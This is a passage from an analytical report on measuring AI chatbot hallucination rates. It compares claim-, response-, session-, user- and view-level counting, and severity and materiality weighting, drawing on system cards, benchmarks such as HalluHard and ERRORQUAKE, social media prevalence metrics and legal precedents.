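| BM25 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 7.5 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
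| E5 + Llama3-8B | 5.7 | 11.2% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 4.0 | 4.7% | 6.8% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.3 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 6.2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

On the civil code, the claim-level and answer-level rates rank the systems in almost the same order, and only GPT-4 with BM25 and Mixtral with E5 change places. This is probably because the systems' answers were closer in length than on the GDPR. The systems averaged between 4.0 and 7.5 claims per answer on the civil code, but between 6.0 and 17.9 on the GDPR. When systems write answers of similar length, it matters less which rate an auditor uses to rank them.

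Under the study's definitions, every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated claim, so a strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one. But on the civil code, the strict rate is higher for five of the eight systems when counting claims and for four when counting answers. GPT-5 with BM25 has a strict claim-level rate five times its ordinary rate. Perhaps the strict rates came from a comparison with different evidence. Whatever the cause, the strict columns don't measure a subset of the errors in the other columns, which also makes the first-place ranking of GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR less reliable.

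Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each source. They concluded that the rankings held up, but although the Llama systems remained among the worst, the best system did not stay first. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest answer-level rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3%. On the expert's questions its rate was 33.8%, tied for fourth of six, and GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest, at 8.5%. Questions with false premises were a particular weakness. GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the original set's eight false-premise questions about the GDPR, but it made at least one error on 30.8% of the expert's 26.

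### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the same two definitions for its next major release, GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again covered the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.8% on the first and 5.8% on the second, according to a news report by Lyubimova. OpenAI's own statements are consistent with both figures but don't confirm them exactly. The card lists the model's hallucination rate with browsing as under 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of answers with search had no errors, so 6.1% had errors. Without search, 12% did.

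A certifier with a 1% limit would therefore pass GPT-5.2 if it counted false claims and fail it if it counted responses containing an error. OpenAI explained in the announcement that claim-level rates are "far lower" because most responses contain many claims.

However, "without errors" in the announcement may have meant without major errors. The announcement implies that 8.8% of answers with search from the preceding model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had errors, and 8.8% is also Lyubimova's figure for responses with a major error. If the announcement left out minor errors, the share of answers with any error was higher.

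The December figures can't be compared directly with those from August. Lyubimova reports errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 7.3% of its responses, while OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% four months earlier. The claim-level rate for nominally the same model had fallen by three-quarters, but its response-level rate had risen by half. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the model may have changed a little. But the pattern suggests that the number of claims per response changed. If the claim-level rate pools all claims, 1.1% of claims can produce errors in 7.3% of responses only when responses average at least 6.6 claims. That minimum assumes that every bad response has exactly one false claim and that every false claim is major. With a realistic share of minor errors, the average must be well above 6.6, and probably well above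 August's 7.5. Either the responses had grown longer or the grader was splitting them into smaller claims. The difference between August's 4.5% and December's 0.8% therefore mostly reflects a change in measurement.

OpenAI changed the definition again in May 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with any factual error, major or not. OpenAI also switched to harder prompts: conversations heavy in factual questions, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says the results do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

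By September, OpenAI had dropped the claim-level rate from the hallucination section. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It reports the response-level rate, which counts responses with any error, and how often the new model repeats the error that the user flagged. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. It warns against reading the absolute rates as production rates, which it expects to be much lower. The results can show that one model does better than another on known trouble spots, but they can't be used to certify how often ordinary users receive a false answer. The comparison may also favor Astra, because some of the conversations may have been selected for errors that Sol itself had made.

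### When almost every response has an error

The response-level rate becomes less useful as answers grow longer. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a research report with 300 claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Halving the claim-level rate would lower that chance only to about 78%, even though the report would have half as many errors on average. Evaluators can keep the rate informative by counting only errors above a chosen severity, as OpenAI did with "major" errors in 2025.

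The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC took this approach to news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Gemini's rate was 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing.

That 45% is a response-level rate, but it covers more than falsehoods. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, and an answer failed if it had a significant issue on any of them. Adding criteria raises the rate, just as adding claims does, because each gives the answer another chance to fail. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, but an answer without sources can still be true. The figure closest to a falsehood rate is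 the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information.

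## The case for counting sessions or exposed users

Many people ask a chatbot several questions in one session. Suppose someone planning a trip asks ten questions about visas, trains and vaccinations, and one response gives the wrong visa rule. The falsehood rate per response is 10%, but a border officer may still turn the traveller away. Anyone who relies on a model for a whole task needs the conversation to be free of serious errors, so the natural unit to count is the session.

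A regulator also has reason to look beyond single responses. Evans and colleagues worried that one AI system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. The share of responses with an error doesn't show how many people a system has misinformed, since 10,000 false responses could reach 10,000 people once each or 100 people 100 times each.

Exposure, meaning that a user was shown a falsehood, is also easier to establish than harm. Evans and colleagues preferred standards based on what an AI system said over standards based on the harm it caused, because an evaluator looking for harm has to trace events well beyond the statement and can miss people who never realise they were deceived. An auditor counting exposures only needs to know what the model wrote and who saw it.

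### Sessions, users and views

Three rates fit this argument, and they can differ widely. The session-level rate is the share of sessions that contain at least one false claim. The average rate per user is the share of each user's responses that contained an error, averaged over users. The view-weighted rate is the share of all response views in which the response contained an error.

Let $b(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ contains a false claim that counts and 0 otherwise, and let $v(y)$ be the number of times people view it. If user $u$ receives $n_u$ responses and $k_u$ of them contain an error, then

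$$R_{\text{session}}=\operatorname{P}\big(b(y)=1\text{ for some }y\text{ in the session}\big),\qquad R_{\text{user}}=\operatorname{E}\!\left(\frac{k_u}{n_u}\right),\qquad R_{\text{view}}=\frac{\operatorname{E}(v\,b)}{\operatorname{E}(v)}.$$

The average in $R_{\text{user}}$ runs over users, and the averages in $R_{\text{view}}$ run over responses.

If 2% of responses contain an error and errors are independent, about 18% of ten-response sessions contain at least one. The formula is the same as for converting claims to responses, and the result again depends on how errors cluster. The share of sessions with an error could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

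The average rate per user matters when some people use the system much more than others. Suppose a model has 100 users:

| Group | Users | Responses per user | Share of responses with an error | Expected responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 90 | 2 | 5% | 9 |
| Heavy users | 10 | 182 | 1% | 18.2 |

The model gives 2,000 responses, and about 27 contain an error, so the response-level rate is 1.4%. Heavy users receive 91% of the responses, so they largely determine this rate. Averaged over users, the rate is 4.6%, because nine in ten users belong to the group with the 5% rate. The two groups could differ this way if experienced users learn which questions the model answers well.

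The share of users who see at least one error differs from both figures. If errors are independent, it is about 10% for the light users, 84% for the heavy users and 17% overall. The heavy users have the lower error rate but are far more likely to see an error because they read more responses. The share must also be measured over a set period. Someone who reads ten responses a day, each with a 2% chance of an error, is almost certain to see one within a month.

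Weighting by views makes no difference when each response is viewed only once, as in most private chats. It matters when people share responses or an operator shows the same response to many people. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and ten of them contain an error. The 990 accurate responses get one view each, but users post the ten with errors online, where each gets 99 views. The response-level rate is then 1%, and the view-weighted rate is 50%.

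### Tests with several turns

Researchers have begun to test factual accuracy over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's response), but they don't necessarily report a session-level rate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each of the first two responses, so every conversation had three turns. The models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim.

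For each of the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims from every response. Their grader, a language model with web search, looked up each claim's source and read its text, including PDFs. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist, the citation was wrong, or the source didn't fully support the claim. For coding, it judged each response as a whole and looked for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

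| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |

Of the 17 set-ups in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average. But the average mixes two units, because the first three columns are shares of claims and the coding column is a share of responses. The rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and partly because they counted a claim with incomplete support as a hallucination, so the rates don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

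The coding results allow a rough estimate of the session-level rate. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search made an error in 15.8% of its coding responses. With three responses per conversation, between 15.8% and 47.4% of its conversations contained an error, and about 40% did if the errors were independent. On the research questions, the grader checked up to 15 claims per conversation. Even at the best system's error rate of 29.6%, more than 99% of conversations with 15 checked claims would contain an error if the errors were independent. A session-level rate would hardly distinguish systems on questions this hard.

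The conversations also show why single-turn tests can mislead. Error rates rose in later turns on the legal, research and medical questions, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. They attribute the fall to coding conversations narrowing from building a program to fixing one function. Their explanation for the rise is plausible, but the follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones. An auditor could separate the two effects by asking the same follow-up question in a fresh session.

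*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on emotional support, where a model might recommend a nearby park or mention the weather. A language model again played the user, in 81 scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Each model was tested with and without 31 tools for looking up maps, weather, news and similar information. A response counted as hallucinated if it mentioned a place, time, event or other fact that came neither from the user nor from a tool. Because the test measures whether the model had a basis for a statement, even a true statement could count as hallucinated.

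For each dialogue, Sui and colleagues divide the number of responses with hallucinated content by the total number of responses, and also by the number of responses with factual content. They then average each ratio over dialogues, excluding dialogues with no factual content from the second average. They chose this method so that every dialogue counts equally, regardless of its length or how many facts it contains.

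Models can rank differently depending on whether the rate is taken over all responses or only those with factual content. With tools, Qwen3-32B hallucinated in 24.1% of all its responses, and the larger Qwen3-235B in 25.5%. Among responses with factual content, Qwen3-32B had the higher rate, 34.0% against 31.4%, because fewer of its responses stated facts. Tools helped all nine models, most of all Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from hallucinating in 54.6% of responses to 17.3%.

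An average over dialogues gives only a minimum for the session-level rate, which is the share of dialogues with an error, just as the average share of false claims gives a minimum for the response-level rate. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average with tools, 5.4%, so at least 5.4% of its dialogues contained a hallucination, and the true share was probably much higher.

### Repeated, corrected and borrowed errors

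An auditor who counts sessions or users has to decide, among other things, whether a repeated error counts again, which isn't an issue when counting single responses. Suppose the model gives the traveller the wrong visa rule in its second response and repeats it in the fifth and eighth. The repeats don't change the session-level rate, since one error is enough for the session to count. The average rate per user includes all three bad responses, while a count of distinct falsehoods includes only one error. Counting distinct falsehoods makes sense for estimating how many false beliefs a user could pick up, and counting every occurrence for estimating how likely the next response is to mislead.

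Counting each wrong reference once per conversation can favour some models over others. Fan and colleagues checked how many of the wrong references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode repeated 34 of 166 (20.5%), while DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated 16 of 433 (3.7%). The rule would therefore probably lower GPT-5.2's total by a larger proportion than DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

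Corrections raise a similar problem. If 18 of 100 sessions contain an error and the model corrects it in six of them, 18% of sessions exposed the user to a falsehood but only 12% ended with it uncorrected. A correction comes too late for a user who has already acted on the error, for example by booking a flight. It is also worth less when the user had to ask for it, because that user already doubted the statement. In TEA-Bench, the simulated user expresses doubt after a hallucination, so the model has a chance to correct itself, but the bad response counts whether or not it does. A certifier could publish both percentages, provided that only explicit corrections count, because a model that later states the right rule without mentioning the wrong one leaves the user to work out which to follow.

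Users also introduce errors. A traveller might write, "Since I don't need a visa, which airport should I fly to?" If the model replies, "As you don't need a visa, fly to the capital," it has asserted something false. TEA-Bench would treat the statement as grounded because it came from the user. HalluHard compares claims with published sources, so it would count the statement as an error if the model attached a citation to it. HalluHard's rule is better for a falsehood rate because the user may have been unsure and now has apparent confirmation, as does a lawyer when a model accepts that the GDPR requires a nonexistent registry. If the model recommends an airport without correcting the user, it has asserted nothing false about visas, so a rate that counts false claims will miss the uncorrected mistake.

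The last difficulty is deciding where a session ends. Closing a chat window used to be a reasonable boundary, but a system with memory can store a false statement on Monday and use it again on Friday. Counting two bad sessions correctly measures exposure, because the user saw the falsehood twice, but the model made only one original mistake. Sui and colleagues leave long-term memory out of their test. An auditor can avoid this problem by replacing the session with a fixed period, such as everything the system told one user in a week.

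For agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, an exposure measure should count only the messages and documents that the user sees. An agent may write hundreds of notes to itself and run searches before it sends the user a short report. TEA-Bench similarly shows its simulated users the model's messages but not its tool calls. This rule misses cases where a false note can lead an agent to book the wrong flight without ever telling the user anything false. Such failures are serious, but a falsehood rate is not the right way to detect them.

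### What social media companies count

Social media companies have published exposure rates for years. They argue, as Facebook (2019) put it, that content does harm by being seen and that views are very unevenly distributed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines the prevalence of a violation as the estimated views of violating content divided by the estimated views of all content. Meta says it assumes that the impact of violating content is proportional to how often people view it.

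YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), which Google commissioned, reviews the method. A view occurs when one person watches a video for any length of time. YouTube samples thousands of views a day and has trained reviewers judge the videos. Its estimates for the five quarters from early 2020 to early 2021 ranged from 0.17% to 0.20%.

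These measures offer precedents for some of the choices above. YouTube counts the views a video received before it was taken down, and Meta counts views of graphic content that occurred before it added a warning cover. An auditor who followed them would count a false response even if the model later corrected it. Meta's reviewers also judge a whole post even when the sampled view showed only part of it. The chatbot equivalent would be to assume that users read every response to the end, which overstates exposure when responses are long.

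Prevalence doesn't measure how many people are affected. At a violative view rate of 0.2%, someone who watches 500 videos a month sees one violative video on average. The rate is the same whether most people see one or a few people see hundreds. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, by contrast, uses both views and viewers as primary metrics.

Arturo Béjar led user protection at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a "material gap" between Meta's narrow definition of prevalence and the distress its products enabled. He wanted companies to publish the percentage of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances every quarter.

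Instagram already had figures of this kind. In a 2021 survey that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) asked each respondent about five problems drawn at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one in the previous seven days. That is far higher than prevalence rates of a fraction of a percent, but counting people instead of views explains only part of the gap. The list also included problems that violate no content rule, such as app crashes and too many advertisements. Béjar himself says that well over 90% of the problems people reported during his first period at Facebook did not technically break company policy.

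The survey also shows that the share of people affected and the amount they see can rank problems differently. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th of the 22 problems by the share of users who reported it, but 7th when Instagram multiplied that share by how often it occurred.

One question asked users whether they had seen anything false or misleading, and 30.3% said they had in the previous seven days, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, the campaign group CCDH's account of the survey. Surveys are a poor way to measure exposure to falsehoods, though, because people who believe a false statement don't know to report it, whereas people who receive an unwanted advance usually know it. A survey of chatbot users would miss the falsehoods they believed and include true statements they wrongly rejected.

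Exposure rates also change when the definition or the grader changes. Google's *Transparency Report* excludes spam from the violative view rate and warns that the rate will rise if YouTube's rules expand to cover new kinds of content. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. A shift of that relative size could put a model with a true rate of 0.8% over a 1% limit without any change in the model.

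### Session length and private logs

The main objection to a session-level rate is that it depends on how long people talk. If 2% of responses contain an error and errors are independent, about 10% of five-response sessions contain one, compared with 18% of ten-response sessions. A model looks worse if people enjoy using it for longer, even though each response is equally reliable. Errors can also change session length, because a user who notices one may leave or stay to argue. In TEA-Bench, the simulated user can end the dialogue early, so models may differ in how many responses they give.

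Fixing the number of turns, as Fan and colleagues did, removes this problem and makes models comparable. But the result describes scripted conversations, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user can't capture the diversity and unpredictability of real people. A certifier with access to real sessions could instead publish separate rates for short, medium and long sessions, or apply the same mix of lengths to every model.

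Access to conversations is the harder problem, because they can contain medical details, business plans and confessions. An auditor can estimate a response-level rate from isolated exchanges with the names removed. To estimate the average rate per user, however, the auditor must link all the system's answers to the same person over the chosen period, which makes that person much easier to identify.

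Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, which can be where a problem is most common. In Instagram's survey, 73.1% of respondents who had been contacted by a fake account in the previous week said it happened in direct messages. Most chatbot conversations are private, so excluding them would leave almost nothing to measure.

A developer could count exposures internally and let an outsider review the method, as Google did with Barnett. But Barnett had no access to YouTube's underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. In a falsehood audit, reviewers decide which statements count as false, so a review with the same limits would only weakly support a certificate.

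The developer could also publish only the distribution of session lengths, without revealing any conversations, and the auditor could combine it with a response-level rate from a separate test. Without data on how errors cluster, the auditor could calculate only a range, such as the 2% to 20% for ten-response sessions.

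## The case for weighting errors by severity or materiality

In a plain count, a wrong middle initial matters as much as a wrong drug dose, whether the auditor counts claims, responses, sessions or views. This misinforms buyers, who care far more about the dose. It also gives developers a poor incentive. If correcting 100 wrong initials takes as much work as correcting ten wrong doses, correcting the initials lowers the count ten times as much.

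The obvious remedy is to count worse errors more heavily, but "worse" has at least three meanings that evaluators often merge. Distance from the truth is how far a statement departs from the facts. Potential harm is how much damage could follow if someone relied on it. Materiality is whether the error would be likely to change what a reasonable reader decides or does. One error can rate high on one of these and low on another:

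| Error | Distance from the truth | Potential harm | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visa deadline is one day too late | Small | Large | High |
| A museum's weekly closing day is Monday instead of Tuesday | Small | Small | High |
| The introduction to a recipe dates the dish to the wrong century | Large | Negligible | Low |
| A novelist researching a plot gets the wrong antidote to a poison | Large | Large | Low |

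If an auditor asks graders only for "severity", some will think of the distance and others of the damage.

### Distance from the truth

Evans and colleagues measured severity by how far a statement is from the truth, not by how much harm it does. A falsehood is severe, in their sense, if any well-informed person would judge it to be obviously far from the truth. They thought there was a stronger case for penalising severe falsehoods than small deviations, and that sanctions should rise sharply with severity.

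They suggested that evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and average the scores. They noticed a problem with a simple average, which is that many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. A footnote offers a correction, in which each claim counts as false to the degree

$$(1-\text{accuracy})^{a}.$$

An obvious falsehood scores 1 and a clearly stated truth scores 0. The evaluator chooses the exponent $a$, which is unrelated to the inclusion indicator $a(c)$ used earlier.

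Suppose one model's answers contain ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and another's contain one falsehood with an accuracy of 0. With $a=1$, the half-truths add up to 5 and the falsehood counts as 1, so the first model looks five times worse. With $a=4$, each half-truth counts as only 0.0625, so the ten add up to 0.625, while the falsehood still counts as 1. The models tie when $a$ is about 3.3.

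If $a$ is close to 0, every claim that falls short of perfect accuracy counts almost fully, so the result is close to a simple count of errors. If $a$ is very large, only claims with an accuracy near 0 count. Even moderate values of $a$ give small errors almost no weight. At $a=4$, a claim with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 0.0001, so 10,000 such claims count as much as one plain falsehood.

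The harder problem is the accuracy score. For a clear proposition, Evans and colleagues suggest using the probability that it is true, and for a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", a looser notion of accuracy. But historians know that Marie Curie died in 1934, so "She died in 1936" has a probability near 0, and so does "She died in 1736". Both get a weight of about 1 whatever the exponent. To treat the first as the smaller error, graders would have to score closeness for precise claims too, and decide how a date two years out compares with a wrong city. Evans and colleagues concede that evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare statements with each other. (They would also treat a falsehood as less severe if the model had hedged it.)

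### Equal error rates, unequal errors

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested whether models with the same error rate make equally bad errors. A language model wrote 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, and 21 open-weight models answered them. Graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. These are the whole-number levels:

| Score | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
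| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Major error | An answer built around the wrong law |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented statute or court case |

The scale mixes different kinds of badness. The lower levels depend on whether a reader would be misled, which is close to materiality, while the top two apply only if the model invented something. An answer about a nonexistent book can therefore be rated more severe than a wrong drug dose. This design also partly explains Wang's finding that fabrications make up 39% of high-severity errors and none of the mildest.

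Wang compared models using a formula from seismology, in which the number of earthquakes at or above magnitude $m$ falls roughly in proportion to $10^{-bm}$. Wang fitted the same curve to model errors. When $b$, the tail index, is small, severe errors make up a relatively large share of the errors in the fitted range. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different tail indices.

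The paper's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both made some error in about 58.6% of answers, but their tail indices were 0.655 and 1.122. Taken at face value, each extra point of severity makes errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral, so DeepSeek should make far more of the worst errors. Wang's own counts, scaled to a million questions, don't bear this out:

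| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or above | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or above | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 or above | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or above | 501 | 752 |

The two models make major errors equally often, and Ministral makes more errors at the other three levels. The tail indices are misleading because Wang's method fits each model's curve from a different starting point. Ministral's curve covers only errors of 2.5 and above, while DeepSeek's includes mild ones. If both curves start at 2.5, DeepSeek's index is about 0.93. The remaining gap arises because DeepSeek makes fewer errors at 2.5, not because it makes more of the most severe errors.

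Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B support the general claim better. In the full results, Gemma made an error in 55.8% of answers and Mistral in 56.4%, but 371 of Gemma's answers scored 3.0 or above, compared with 41 of Mistral's. A plain error rate would not show that ninefold difference. The size of the gap is uncertain. In earlier results on 4,000 of the questions, the largest gap at this level between two models with similar error rates was about 3.5-fold, and Gemma's error rate was only 38.7%. Between the two sets of results, the larger models' error rates hardly changed while the smallest models' rose sharply, which suggests that the grading of the small models changed.

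The weak point is the graders, two language models that scored each answer against a reference answer. Wang averaged their scores if they were within one point of each other, and otherwise added a third grader and took the median. The two models' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was only 0.37 before any tie-break, and their average had a reliability of 0.55. Three human experts did much better on a sample of 519 answers, with 0.66 for a single expert and 0.85 for the average of all three. The second grader also often failed to score answers from small models, so only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers got two scores.

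The model graders were also too harsh. In a pilot of 100 answers, they scored nine at 3.0 or above, and a human expert agreed on two of those. They missed no errors that the expert considered major. In a separate check of 340 answers that had received a 2.0, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. A certifier who used such graders would greatly overstate the rate of major errors, even if the ranking of models was roughly right.

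Wang attributes the figure of 85 pairs to human-consensus scores, but the model graders' scores produce only 31. The lower figure is better supported because the human study described in the paper covered about 35 answers from each of 15 models.

### Harm in clinical notes

Doctors can better judge harm because they can say what an error would do to a patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied language models that summarise medical consultations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences across 18 experimental set-ups and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

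About 0.65% of sentences therefore contained a significant hallucination. A certifier with a limit of 1% of sentences would fail these systems if it counted all hallucinations, but pass them if it counted only significant ones. The result depends on the definition of "significant", so it matters who applies it. In their 2024 preprint, Asgari and colleagues all listed an affiliation with Tortus AI, which sells AI tools to clinicians. A certifier would want independent clinicians to repeat the grading, although the affiliation is not evidence that the labels are wrong.

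*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients. The review's lead author has since helped to develop a method for doing so. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to generated clinical text. In this kind of analysis, engineers list the ways a system can fail and typically rate each by how bad its effects would be, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. Rating detection is useful because a pharmacist will probably stop a dose that is a thousand times too high but may not notice one that is double the correct dose, so the error closer to the truth may be the more dangerous one.

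### Weighting the subject instead of the error

A weighted rate also needs a denominator, which can't be total severity because true claims have no severity. An auditor can weight only the errors and divide by the unweighted number of claims, which gives an average severity per claim. Or the auditor can weight every claim, true or false, by how much an error in it would matter, as $w(c)$ does in the earlier notation. A correct statement of a dose then carries the same weight as a wrong one, and the result is a percentage between 0 and 100.

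Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, weight whole questions. Annotators gave each of 2,170 questions about images a risk level $r$ from 1 to 5. If $M(x)$ is the hallucination score of the answer to question $x$, the overall score is

$$\frac{\sum_x r_x\,M(x)}{\sum_x r_x}.$$

A hallucination on a level-5 question counts five times as much as an equally bad one on a level-1 question. But the risk level is assigned to each question, so if $M$ only records whether an answer contains a hallucination, misspelling a drug's name counts as much as getting the dose wrong in answer to the same question.

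In August 2026, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, proposed weighting scientific claims by how connected their subject is. They argue that an error about a central concept can spread through every later step that depends on it, while an error about an obscure one stays local. They built a graph of biomedical concepts from the literature and gave each claim the weight

$$w(c)=1+\log(1+d),$$

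where $d$ is the number of links that the claim's concept has in the graph. A claim about a concept outside the graph gets a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, a concept with one link gets about 1.7 and a concept with 100 links about 5.6, so even the best-connected concepts can't swamp the score. A supported claim adds no penalty, an unverifiable one adds half a penalty and a refuted one a full penalty.

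The weighting changed the ranking of ten models considerably. On 800 questions about proteins, Grok-4.1-Fast had the second-lowest hallucination severity before weighting and the second-highest after it. On 495 questions based on pathology images, it went from second-best to worst. These scores cover the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers, so they don't measure the falsehood rate of the final answers alone.

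A concept's connectedness is also a poor measure of how harmful an error about it would be. A rare but fatal drug interaction may have few links in the graph, so an error about it would get a low weight. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues found that replacing false claims with correct ones often fixed a failed answer when the concept was well connected, but almost never when it was rare. They treat ease of repair and reach as separate properties, and their weight covers only reach. The weight also assumes that errors spread along the graph's links, rather than measuring how far a particular error spread.

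### Precedents in translation and law

Translators have weighted errors for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for judging translations, a reviewer assigns each error a category and a severity level. A minor error doesn't impede understanding, a major one changes the meaning or confuses the reader, and a critical one makes the text unfit for use or could cause serious harm. These levels are commonly weighted 1, 5 and 25. The reviewer adds up the weights and divides by the length of the text, so the score is an average severity rather than the share of the text that is wrong.

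The weights are conventions that vary between users. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues at Google (2021) used 5 for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage so bad that it hardly counted as a translation. They chose weights that kept the ranking of translation systems stable while still distinguishing between them. Such weights are sensible for comparing systems, but they don't show that a major error is five times as bad for the reader as a minor one.

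The law on misleading statements instead treats facts as either material or not. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a looser test, whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, partly because companies would then bury shareholders in trivial information. The clinical study's criterion resembles the looser test, since it includes any hallucination that *could* affect a patient's care. Fewer than 44% of the hallucinations would presumably meet a "would probably" test.

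Securities law also separates how material a misstatement is from how far it is from the truth. Accountants used to treat a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial, but in 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies not to rely on that rule alone. A small misstatement can be material if it turns a loss into a profit. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the materiality of an event that may never happen, such as a merger, depends on both its probability and its size. A certifier could judge a model's false statement about a rare side effect the same way, by the side effect's probability and severity.

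The US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (1983) applies a similar test to consumers, under which a claim is material if it is likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct towards it. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about health, safety or cost. The presumption about health, safety and cost would transfer well to chatbots, because graders would not have to debate whether each wrong dose is material. The presumption about express claims would transfer poorly, because an advertiser normally makes a claim to sell something, whereas a chatbot adds background facts that nobody asked for. Presuming that all of those facts are material would mean counting every error equally again.

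### Averages, thresholds and separate rates

An auditor who has labelled the errors can combine them into a weighted average, count only those above a threshold, or publish a rate for each level. Suppose two models each make 10,000 claims, and the auditor uses the common MQM weights:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 150 | 25 |
| Major errors | 0 | 5 |
| Critical errors | 0 | 4 |
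| Claims with any error | 1.5% | 0.34% |
| Weighted total (1, 5, 25) | 150 | 150 |
| Claims with a major or critical error | 0% | 0.09% |

With a 1% limit on all errors, model A fails and model B passes, although only B makes errors that could seriously hurt someone. The weighted totals tie when a critical error counts 25, but the ranking depends on the weight the auditor chooses. If a critical error counted 10, B's total would fall to 90 and B would look better; if it counted 50, B's total would rise to 250 and A would look better.

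Severity weights are value judgements, as critics can fairly object, but so are equal weights, and few people would defend equal weights if they had to state that choice. The objection is stronger against a single weighted score, which hides the judgement in a total. If the auditor publishes the rate for each severity level, a hospital and a publisher can apply different weights to the same data.

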